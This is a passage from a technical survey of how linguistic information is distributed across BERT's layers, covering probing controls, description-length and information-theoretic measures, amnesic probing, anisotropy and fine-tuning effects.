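| ELMo, layer 1 | **97.2** | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | **31.4** |

In part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 has the highest accuracy and layer 2 the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to part of speech, and that this is easier at layer 1. But when they used a simple probe to find each word's parent in the dependency tree, layer 1 had both higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

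In BERT, part-of-speech probes would probably be more selective on higher layers, because word identity is harder to recover there too. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word from its BERT-base vector. Accuracy was highest at layer 0, at about 85%, and fell steadily until layer 11.

However, a layer can become more selective without representing grammar any better. Suppose a probe scores 96% on real tags at two layers, but 70% on random tags at the lower one and 60% at the higher one. Selectivity rises from 26 to 36 points only because the higher layer has lost information about word identity. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

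In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, and design them to rule out other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

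### What a probe can learn from neighbouring words

Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise single words, but a BERT vector also contains information about nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict which of 8,282 words were a token's neighbours, using only the token's vector.

| Word to name | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 2 | 51.2 |
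| Two words away | 6 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5 | 14.7 |

At layer 0, the probes identified a word's neighbours only 6 to 12% of the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that a probe might learn its task entirely from the identities of neighbouring words. Part of speech depends mostly on a word and its immediate neighbours, which the lower layers represent best. Parsing and semantic tasks need words from further away, which are easiest to identify in the middle layers. This difference could produce much of the order that the pipeline view describes, even if BERT represented no grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can rule this out, because even an untrained network may store the context, though in a less convenient form.

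The idea does not easily explain every layer curve. Liu and colleagues' linear probes for dependencies did best at layers 8 and 9, where all the neighbouring words were already becoming harder to identify. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test words more than three places away, so those words could still contribute.

They also found that the best layer can depend on how much data the probe receives. With up to 1,024 training examples, a probe for dependency labels did better on layer 0 than on layer 6, but with more examples it did better on layer 6. They suggest that the probe first learns simple rules, such as "the" being a determiner, which are easiest to learn from vectors that clearly identify the word.

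### Why processing a sentence cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the question that control tasks try to answer. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic label, the quantity that also underlies NMI. If S is a sentence, T is a label and BERT(S) is the full set of vectors, then

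I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The first step holds because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing cannot add information about the label. The second step assumes that no two sentences produce identical vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, which means the vectors retain all the information in the sentence. The two quantities must therefore be equal.

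The same reasoning applies to every layer, and to a BERT with random weights, as long as different sentences keep different vectors. Differences in probe results between layers can therefore reflect only how easily a probe can extract information, not how much information each layer contains.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. Any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher who wants to measure the information should use the most accurate probe available. On this view, learning the task and extracting the structure are the same thing. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of learning a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same random label, so a lookup table is the ideal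 solution.

They then estimated how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. The fastText vector reduces it to 0.39 bits and BERT's vector to 0.23, so BERT adds 0.16 bits. In six of the languages, BERT only matched fastText or did worse. With a perfect probe, BERT should never do worse, because its vector also identifies the word. The probes, trained on limited data, must have missed some of the information in BERT's vectors.

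There are originally 4.48 bits of uncertainty about the type of dependency between two English words, which fall to 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT. BERT therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains after the words themselves are known. Pimentel and colleagues describe this gain as about 12%, which sounds smaller because it is a share of the original 4.48 bits.

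They accept that ease of extraction is worth studying and recommend that future work define it properly. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

### Description length

A month earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed measuring this ease by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Fayyaz and colleagues later applied this measure to BERT.

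One version, called online coding, sends the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 words and 8 possible labels, so encoding each label takes 3 bits without a probe. The first 100 labels take 300 bits. After training on them with one layer's vectors, the probe needs only 1 bit for each of the next 300 labels. After training on all 400, it needs 0.2 bits for each of the last 600. The total is 300 + 300 + 120 = 720 bits, compared with 3,000 without a probe. If a probe trained on another layer's vectors needs 2 bits for each of the middle 300 labels but the same 0.2 bits for each of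 the last 600, the total is 1,020 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second needs more data to get there.

The table shows Voita and Titov's results for ELMo from a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
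| 1 | **97.5** | 91.9 | **96** | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to encode. A second version of the method, which removes unnecessary units from the probe during training, gives a similar result. At layer 0, it keeps 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

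Layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on accuracy and description length, but worse on selectivity. Selectivity penalises a layer that makes words easy to memorise, whereas description length favours a layer with any information that helps the probe learn the labels, including word identity. Researchers comparing layers therefore have to decide whether to credit a layer when the probe uses word identity to learn the labels.

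Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov retrained the probe from another random starting point, layers 1 and 2 swapped places in the ranking by accuracy but not in the ranking by description length.

ELMo's layers were also compared on seven of the edge-probing tasks, from part of speech to relation classification. With the version that removes units, layer 1 gave the shortest description on all seven. With online coding, layer 2 was slightly better for named entities and relations. So even coreference and semantic roles, which the pipeline view places late, were easiest to learn from layer 1. But ELMo has only two context layers, so these results are weak evidence about the order in which BERT's layers encode these properties.

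The compression scores that Fayyaz and colleagues report for BERT-base can be compared between layers but not between tasks. The best compression is 16.87 for named entities and 4.58 for coreference, but coreference has only two labels. After compression, each label takes about 0.25 bits for named entities and 0.22 for coreference.

### Memorisable answers in edge-probing data

Some of the confusion about what probes learn comes from the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used for edge probing and similar tests. They counted test items that also appear in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test without using context.

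They then removed these items and compared BERT-base with a randomly initialised copy, using a linear probe on the last layer. The table gives percentages.

| Task | Items that can be memorised | BERT on the rest | Untrained BERT on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98.1 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Named entities | 70.5 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Dependency type | 38.0 | 69.4 | 32.6 |
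| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 55.1 | 22.4 |

Removing the items lowered untrained BERT's accuracy much more than trained BERT's. On part of speech, untrained BERT fell from about 62% to 17%, while trained BERT fell from about 97% to 82%. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that with clean data, even an ordinary probe shows the effect of training, so measuring description length may be unnecessary.

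Ray Choudhury and Kalra's conclusion goes a little too far. The gap between the trained and untrained models on part of speech was already about 35 points before they removed anything. In Voita and Titov's experiments it was only about two points, but their "untrained" ELMo kept its trained layer 0, which made it a much stronger baseline. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that, with plenty of data, the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe hardly depends on the vectors. But the description length also includes the bits needed to encode the labels that the probe fails to predict, and that number still depends on the vectors.

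Training BERT did not clearly improve probe accuracy on every task. In one dataset, a linear probe detected whether two words have a dependency link with 64.5% accuracy on trained BERT and 63.1% on untrained BERT. The probe's input was the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear probe on an average cannot compare one word with the other. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% on trained BERT and 80.1% on untrained BERT.

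These flaws could affect the pipeline view. The share of memorisable items tends to be highest for the tasks it places in the lowest layers, ranging from 98% for part of speech to 3% for relations, although named entities do not fit this order. If layer 0 can already solve most of a task, the remaining improvement may come early for reasons unrelated to how BERT processes grammar. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used only the last layer, so testing this would require repeating Tenney and colleagues' cumulative scoring on the filtered data.

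### Removing a property from BERT

None of these controls tests whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar and colleagues, tests this by removing one property at a time from BERT-base's vectors and measuring how well the model still predicts words.

They removed each property through repeated linear projection. A linear probe first learns a direction w that helps predict the property. The projection then subtracts the part of each vector h that lies along that direction:

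h′ = h − (w · h) w

This form assumes w has length 1. For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe then computes w · h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as it does for every projected vector. A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so the process repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

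Removing many directions could damage any vector, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the effect at the last layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. In this setting, its accuracy is about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
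|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions, but phrase boundaries don't, at least at the last layer, even though a probe detects them with accuracy about 25 points above guessing. The result for dependencies is much less certain, because removing dependency information took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions hurt predictions almost as much.

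When the word was masked, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57% and the pattern was similar. For dependencies, the procedure removed 820 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. Word prediction accuracy fell to 4.67% whether it removed the real or the random directions, so this test provides no evidence about dependencies.

Removing part-of-speech information also reduced accuracy more for some kinds of words than others. With the 12-tag scheme, accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted a content word in place of a function word, such as "rotate" instead of "and". It seems to need part-of-speech information mainly to identify where a function word belongs.

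### How far damage agrees with probe accuracy

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The correlation calculated from their data is about −0.09, with a p-value of 0.87.

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much a probe detects. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table, but always guessing "not a name" would be right 86% of the time. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each probe's score raises the rank correlation to 0.77.

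With only six properties, even that could arise by chance, and part of the damage comes from the number of directions removed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that probe scores are unrelated in general to how much BERT uses a property. Phrase boundaries are still a clear example of information that a probe can extract but that BERT's final prediction step doesn't need.

### Damage at each layer

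To find where BERT uses a property, Elazar and colleagues removed that property at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much more word prediction worsened than it did after random removal. They used the 12-tag version of part of speech.

For masked words, removing part-of-speech information harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing named-entity information did the most harm at layer 4, removing the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and removing the end of a phrase at layer 6. Yet linear probes could extract a masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Probing alone would therefore suggest that this property belongs near the top, although removing it much earlier already harms the prediction.

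For visible words, part of speech and named entities both mattered most at layer 11, where removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by an extra 41 and 31 percentage points. This contradicts the pipeline view's placement of part of speech in the early layers. But BERT has little chance to recover information removed near the top. Probes on later layers identified part of speech 6 to 13 points less accurately than usual after it was removed at one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurately after it was removed in the upper layers. The peak at layer 11 may therefore partly reflect how few layers remain.

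After part-of-speech information was removed from masked words at layer 2, probes on later layers identified the part of speech only 33 to 42% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common tag. Because the word itself is hidden, BERT can't use it to recover the part of speech.

The method removes only what linear probes can find, and it may also remove other features correlated with the property. To check for the second problem, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its prediction step. Word prediction recovered fully for most properties, but not for dependencies.

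### Reading predictions from every layer

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, used BERT's existing predictor instead of training a probe. For each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of English online reviews, they gave the predictor the vector from each of the thirteen layers, instead of only layer 12, and recorded its top choice.

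Aoyama and Schneider then applied the expected-layer formula to two scores, the share of predictions with the right part of speech and the share that were exactly the right word. The expected layer was 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the word, compared with 6.5 if scores improved equally at every layer. Part-of-speech accuracy improved mostly in the lower layers, while word accuracy improved more evenly. They see this as support for the finding that syntax is concentrated in lower layers and semantics is spread out.

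The two scores are related, however, because a prediction that matches the exact word also has the right part of speech. The part-of-speech score can therefore never be lower than the exact-word score. Predicting the exact word also requires both grammar and meaning, so the exact-word score does not measure semantics alone.

The results varied more between types of word than between the two scores:

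| Type of word | Expected layer, part of speech | Expected layer, exact word |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, such as "to" in "to go" | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

Words from small classes generally have lower expected layers, probably because there are fewer candidates. Pronouns are an exception. For example, when "us" was masked in a review containing the phrase "made us feel secure", the top prediction at layer 3 was "to". "Us" did not become the top prediction until layer 11, even though "our" appears nearby.

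The main weakness of the method is that BERT learned to predict words only from layer 12. A lower layer may contain the right information in a form that the predictor can't use, so poor predictions from that layer don't show that the information is missing.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

Another way to test whether a syntax probe measures something that models use is to compare models. If it does, models with higher probe scores should be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared 32 models and found no such relationship. It measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here".

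The comparison covers only English and includes no interventions. Most of the models also did well on BLiMP, which leaves fewer differences for probe scores to explain. The study compares models rather than layers, so it does not contradict the finding that syntax is easiest to extract from BERT's middle layers.

### Rebuilding BERT's vectors from linguistic features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts a layer's vectors from known features of each token. They measured how much of the vectors' variance the regression left unexplained, then removed one group of features and measured again. Suppose the full regression leaves 50% unexplained, and this rises to 52% without the syntactic features and to 60% without the features of the words themselves. The words then contribute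 more to the vectors than syntax does, even if a classifier can extract both equally well.

The researchers tested BERT-base on about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented words with fastText vectors and syntax with parts of speech, dependency labels and positions in the sentence tree. At every layer, removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic features did. But removing the syntactic features also increased it, so syntax accounts for some of the variation in BERT's vectors that the word vectors do not.

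Syntax therefore accounts for less of the variation than the words do, which may explain why k-means often misses syntax that a trained probe can find.

The comparison depends on the chosen features, and detailed word vectors have an advantage over a short list of grammatical labels. The syntactic group also included sentence length and word position, which other studies treat as surface features. Shen and colleagues removed features from the regression and left BERT unchanged, so their results show how much of BERT's vectors the features account for, but not whether BERT uses them.

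## Why the last layers often score lower

Most of BERT's scores fall over its last few layers, but by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues' linear probes lose at most about 4 points between their best layer and layer 12, while Jawahar and colleagues' clusters match chunk types only half as well at layer 12 as at layer 1. A few scores, such as those for word senses and the odd-word-out test, are highest at the top. An explanation has to account for this selective decline rather than a general loss of information. Researchers have pointed to the training task, the geometry of the vectors, compression inside the network, and the choice of vector to represent a sentence.

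### The training task

During training, BERT predicts each masked word from the last-layer vector at its position. That vector only has to help predict that word, while vectors in lower layers also provide context for other tokens. Syntax could become harder to extract in the last layers because BERT has already used it to predict the word.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested how much depends on the training task. They trained three six-layer Transformers with the same design and starting weights on the same English text. One learned to translate, one to predict the next word, and one to fill in masked words, as BERT does. For the translation model, they examined only the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence.

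At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a token's vector and the input word. This is hard to do directly with vectors of 512 numbers, so they sorted the vectors for 5 million occurrences of common words into 10,000 clusters and used each vector's cluster number in place of the vector.

Information about the input word fell steadily from bottom to top in the next-word model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction.

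The recovery could mean that the model copies its input or predicts the word from context. To find out which, the researchers replaced some input words with random ones, as BERT's training does, and looked only at those positions. Information about the random word fell from layer to layer, while information about the original word rose. The top layers therefore reflect the model's prediction.

Information that has faded from a token's vector can return in a later layer, because the vector can gain information from the vectors of other tokens. Processing a sentence cannot, however, add information about it to all the tokens' vectors taken together.

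A second test gave the same curve without estimating mutual information. For each of 100 words, the researchers collected 1,000 occurrences and mixed them with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They then checked how many of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

They also used nearest neighbours to test for syntax, using CCG supertags, which specify what kinds of phrase a word combines with and on which side. In the masked model, neighbours shared a supertag less often in the higher layers. After layer 2, neighbours also became less likely to share the same adjacent words. So training a model to fill in masked words can by itself produce a decline in syntactic information near the top.

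The translation encoder is a useful contrast because its last layer isn't used to predict words directly. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks in which scores for constituents rose and then fell across the layers of a language model, but kept improving up to the last layer of a translation encoder.

The results held for two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different starting weights. But the researchers used small models they had trained themselves, not the released BERT. Clusters and nearest neighbours can also miss information that a trained probe would find.

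### Signs of word reconstruction in BERT

If BERT also reconstructs words near the top, scores that depend on word identity should rise again there, and some do. Jawahar and colleagues' word-content score rises from 42.8% at layer 11 to 49.1% at layer 12. Their clustering score for chunks rises slightly between the same layers, and Gupta and colleagues' clusters for English BERT improve for both part of speech and phrase type.

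Neither study tested whether these rises reflect word reconstruction, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The word-content probe uses the [CLS] vector, and BERT is not trained to predict a word from that vector. The rise for chunks is small enough to be random variation. In multilingual BERT, which has the same training task, Gupta and colleagues' scores fall slightly at layer 12.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes for identifying a word from its own vector became steadily less accurate up to layer 11. If BERT-base reconstructs the word at all, it therefore seems to start later than the six-layer model, which did so in its top third. Syntax scores start to fall earlier, around layers 8 to 10. The training task could still explain this earlier decline if BERT discards details of context before the word becomes easy to identify, but the evidence from BERT does not show that it does.

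### Vectors that point in similar directions

The geometry of the vectors can also lower scores, especially for methods that rely on distance. Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be about 0 if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, but it was above 0 in every layer after the input and generally higher in upper layers.

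This tendency is called anisotropy. It was most extreme in GPT-2's last layer, where even unrelated words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, and was much milder in BERT. Ethayarajh also found that, after correcting for anisotropy, uses of the same word were less alike in higher layers. This fits the explanation that chunk clusters get worse partly because different uses of words like "of" move apart.

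In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of the effect to a few very large numbers in each vector, often only one to three. These "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity. If the vectors for two unrelated words are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), their cosine is about 0.99, but without the first number it is 0. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that these dimensions are often not the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour.

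They recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every dimension then has an average of 0 and the same spread, so none can dominate the similarity score because of its scale. A low score before this correction may therefore reflect a few dimensions with large values rather than a lack of linguistic information.

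Anisotropy affects cosine similarity and straight-line distance differently. If all vectors share the same large value in one dimension, their cosines go up but the straight-line distances between them stay the same. Standard k-means uses straight-line distances, so a dimension distorts its clusters only if the values in that dimension vary widely.

Jawahar and colleagues' phrase vectors could turn a large value shared by all tokens into variation between phrases, because part of each phrase vector is the elementwise product of the first and last tokens' vectors. Suppose token values lie between 9 and 11 in one dimension and between −1 and 1 in another. Both ranges are equally wide, but the products range from 81 to 121 in the first dimension and from −1 to 1 in the second. The first range is now 20 times as wide, and k-means squares the differences. Nobody has shown that this lowered the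 chunk scores at BERT's upper layers. Repeating the clustering with standardised vectors would be a simple test.

Trained probes are much less sensitive to scale. A linear probe can give a rogue dimension a small weight, and its constant term can cancel a value that all the vectors share. This could explain why the upper layers' scores drop only a few points with linear probes but much more with clustering.

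Probes aren't completely immune, however. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, point out that a linear regression becomes unstable when most of the variation lies in a few directions. They add a penalty on large weights to prevent this. They also found that in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, the variation is spread most evenly in the middle layers. Their layer-by-layer measurements do not include BERT.

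### Compression in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) asked instead why middle layers do well. They took vectors for whole texts from every layer of several models, including BERT, left-to-right models such as Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. They tested these vectors on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16%.

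Part of the best layer's advantage over the last comes from how it is chosen. If researchers pick the best layer after seeing the results, it can never score lower than the last one. If BERT's twelve layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last would score highest on only about one task in twelve. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than how often it occurs. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on three other models, reports an average gap of between 2.1 and 4.0 percentage points between the best layer and the last.

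To explain the pattern, *Layer by Layer* uses matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of vectors is spread over different directions. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token in a text. The matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues λᵢ show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

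S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is the same formula as for the entropy of labels, with directions in place of labels. The general version has an extra setting, α. Skean and colleagues mostly use α = 1, which gives the formula here. The table shows the entropy of two tokens whose vectors have length 1.

| Vectors | Cosine | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
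| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.47 bits |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 bits |

Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the variation among the vectors, which Skean and colleagues call compression. In Pythia, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers filter out irrelevant detail while keeping what the tasks need, so the best results often come from near them.

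This account does not easily explain BERT, whose entropy stays high and changes little across layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model with access to the whole text at once has less need to discard information. BERT's middle layers can therefore score higher than its last ones without being the most compressed.

BERT's fairly flat entropy curve is compatible with a mild increase in anisotropy towards the top layers, but not with a collapse like GPT-2's. Anisotropy lowers matrix-based entropy because one direction accounts for more of the vectors' total squared length, but moderate anisotropy doesn't lower it by much. For 30 token vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.4 between every pair, the entropy is 3.8 bits, compared with a maximum of 4.9.

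Two other measures track BERT's performance on the tasks more closely. The first is the entropy of a whole collection of texts, calculated from the average vector of each text. The second is how tightly slightly altered copies of the same text, such as ones with typing errors, group together. Both were strongly associated with the scores of BERT's layers. But BERT-base has only twelve layers, and an association across them cannot show what causes the differences in score.

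### Masked image models

Skean and colleagues also tested five image models by training classifiers on each layer to recognise what a picture shows. In four of them, accuracy rose through to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, and its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the peak in the middle comes from predicting a sequence in one direction, not from working with language.

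Two of the four models whose scores improved through the last layer, BEiT and MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. This complicates the explanation based on BERT's training task, because if filling in gaps were enough to make the last layers less useful, these models' scores should drop there too.

MAE's separate decoder may explain the difference. It rebuilds the image from the encoder's output, so the encoder's last layer does not have to make the prediction itself. In that respect, MAE is more like the translation encoder than like BERT. BEiT is harder to explain, because it predicts the hidden patches directly from its last layer.

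The classification task may also matter. Image classification concerns the whole image, whereas most of the BERT scores that decline concern the grammar of particular words or phrases. BERT's last layer does well at separating medical texts from subtitles, a task more like image classification. The image results therefore do not rule out the training-task explanation, but they show that masked training alone does not determine which layer is best.

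Even where the last layer is the best single layer, it may not contain everything useful. Batra and colleagues found that combining MAE's last three layers raised its accuracy at telling car models apart from 7.4% to 15.5%.

### The vector that represents a sentence

The decline also depends on which vector the researcher takes from each layer. Jawahar and colleagues' ten sentence tests all use the [CLS] token. At layer 0 its vector is the same for every sentence, so the lowest layers' scores partly reflect how quickly self-attention adds information to it. BERT is trained to use the top layer's [CLS] vector to predict whether one passage follows another, which does not require knowing the depth of a sentence's syntax tree or whether its object is singular or plural. The [CLS] scores could therefore rise and fall even if the other tokens' vectors contained the same information in every layer.

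The decline also appears with vectors other than [CLS], both when probes predict sentence length from averaged vectors and in Liu and colleagues' tests on single words. Averaged vectors still scored higher than [CLS] in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

The choice of vector can have a much larger effect in left-to-right models. Each token in these models has access only to the text before it, so researchers often use the last token's vector to represent the sentence. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sentence vectors from LLaMA-2-7B against people's ratings of sentence similarity. The average correlation with the ratings was 31.9 out of 100 for the last token's vector and 47.1 for the mean of all the tokens' vectors. The last token's vector reached 74.9 when the researchers prompted the model to express the sentence's meaning in one word.

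All three results come from layer 27 of the model's 32, so changing the input and the choice of vector moved the score by up to 43 points within a single layer.

### How fine-tuning changes the upper layers

If the last layers are specialised for the training task, further training on a different task (fine-tuning) should change them most. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, although training it to parse dependencies changed most of the network. Training it to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another had shallower effects. They concluded that BERT does not forget large amounts of linguistic information during fine-tuning.

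In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) disagree with that last conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks, saved copies of the model during training, and trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on layer 7 of each copy. They repeated every run five times with different random seeds.

| Fine-tuning task | Change in how well the probe recovers trees |
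|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Large loss that continues throughout |
| Constituency parsing | Large early gain that lasts |
| Dependency parsing | Large early gain that lasts |
| Semantic roles | Early loss of about 12 points in correct links, then a slow decline |
| Question answering | Gradual loss |
| Detecting paraphrases | Small, steady loss |

The loss for part-of-speech tagging is surprising, since tagging is a grammatical task. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues suggest that a word and its near neighbours usually determine its part of speech, so the whole tree is of little use for tagging. They describe the three semantic tasks as mostly preserving syntax because the correlation between predicted and true tree distances stayed stable even when the number of correct links fell. However, a loss of 12 points is hard to describe that way.

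They measured only layer 7, so how much more the upper layers changed is unknown, but their results show that fine-tuning can alter how BERT encodes syntax well below the top layer. Researchers therefore cannot use the layer curves for the original BERT to determine which layer of a fine-tuned version is best for syntax.

Fine-tuning can also damage the geometry of a model's vectors. Batra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to predict which emoji belongs to a tweet, and its accuracy on held-out tweets began to fall after about 10,000 training steps. They attribute the decline to the vectors collapsing into fewer directions. Accuracy stayed stable when they added a penalty for uneven variation and for classes that lie too close together. Ordinary overfitting can also cause accuracy to fall, but the effect of the penalty suggests that geometry contributed.

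### Recent models that do best near the top

Several studies from 2026 contradict the idea that middle layers are generally best. The broadest, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both before and after training to follow instructions, and two embedding models, which are trained specifically to produce vectors for texts.

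One of their tests uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but has a different meaning. In an invented example, the original is "The museum is in Paris", the paraphrase is "Paris is where you'll find the museum", and the distractor is "The museum is in Rome". A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered higher up with averaged token vectors, but mostly stayed level or rose slowly over the same layers with the last token's vector.

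The researchers then tested every layer on the same benchmark collection that Skean and colleagues used. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose over the early layers, dipped in the middle and recovered near the top. Clustering and reranking scores did not dip. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not always the very last.

This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' account of compression. The dip was at 40 to 60% of the models' depth, where entropy is lowest or just beginning to rise and where their account places the strongest vectors. One of the embedding models, which lets every token attend to the whole text as BERT does, had a similar dip although its entropy stayed roughly constant. So the dip doesn't seem to require compression, and compression doesn't seem to be enough to make the middle layers useful.

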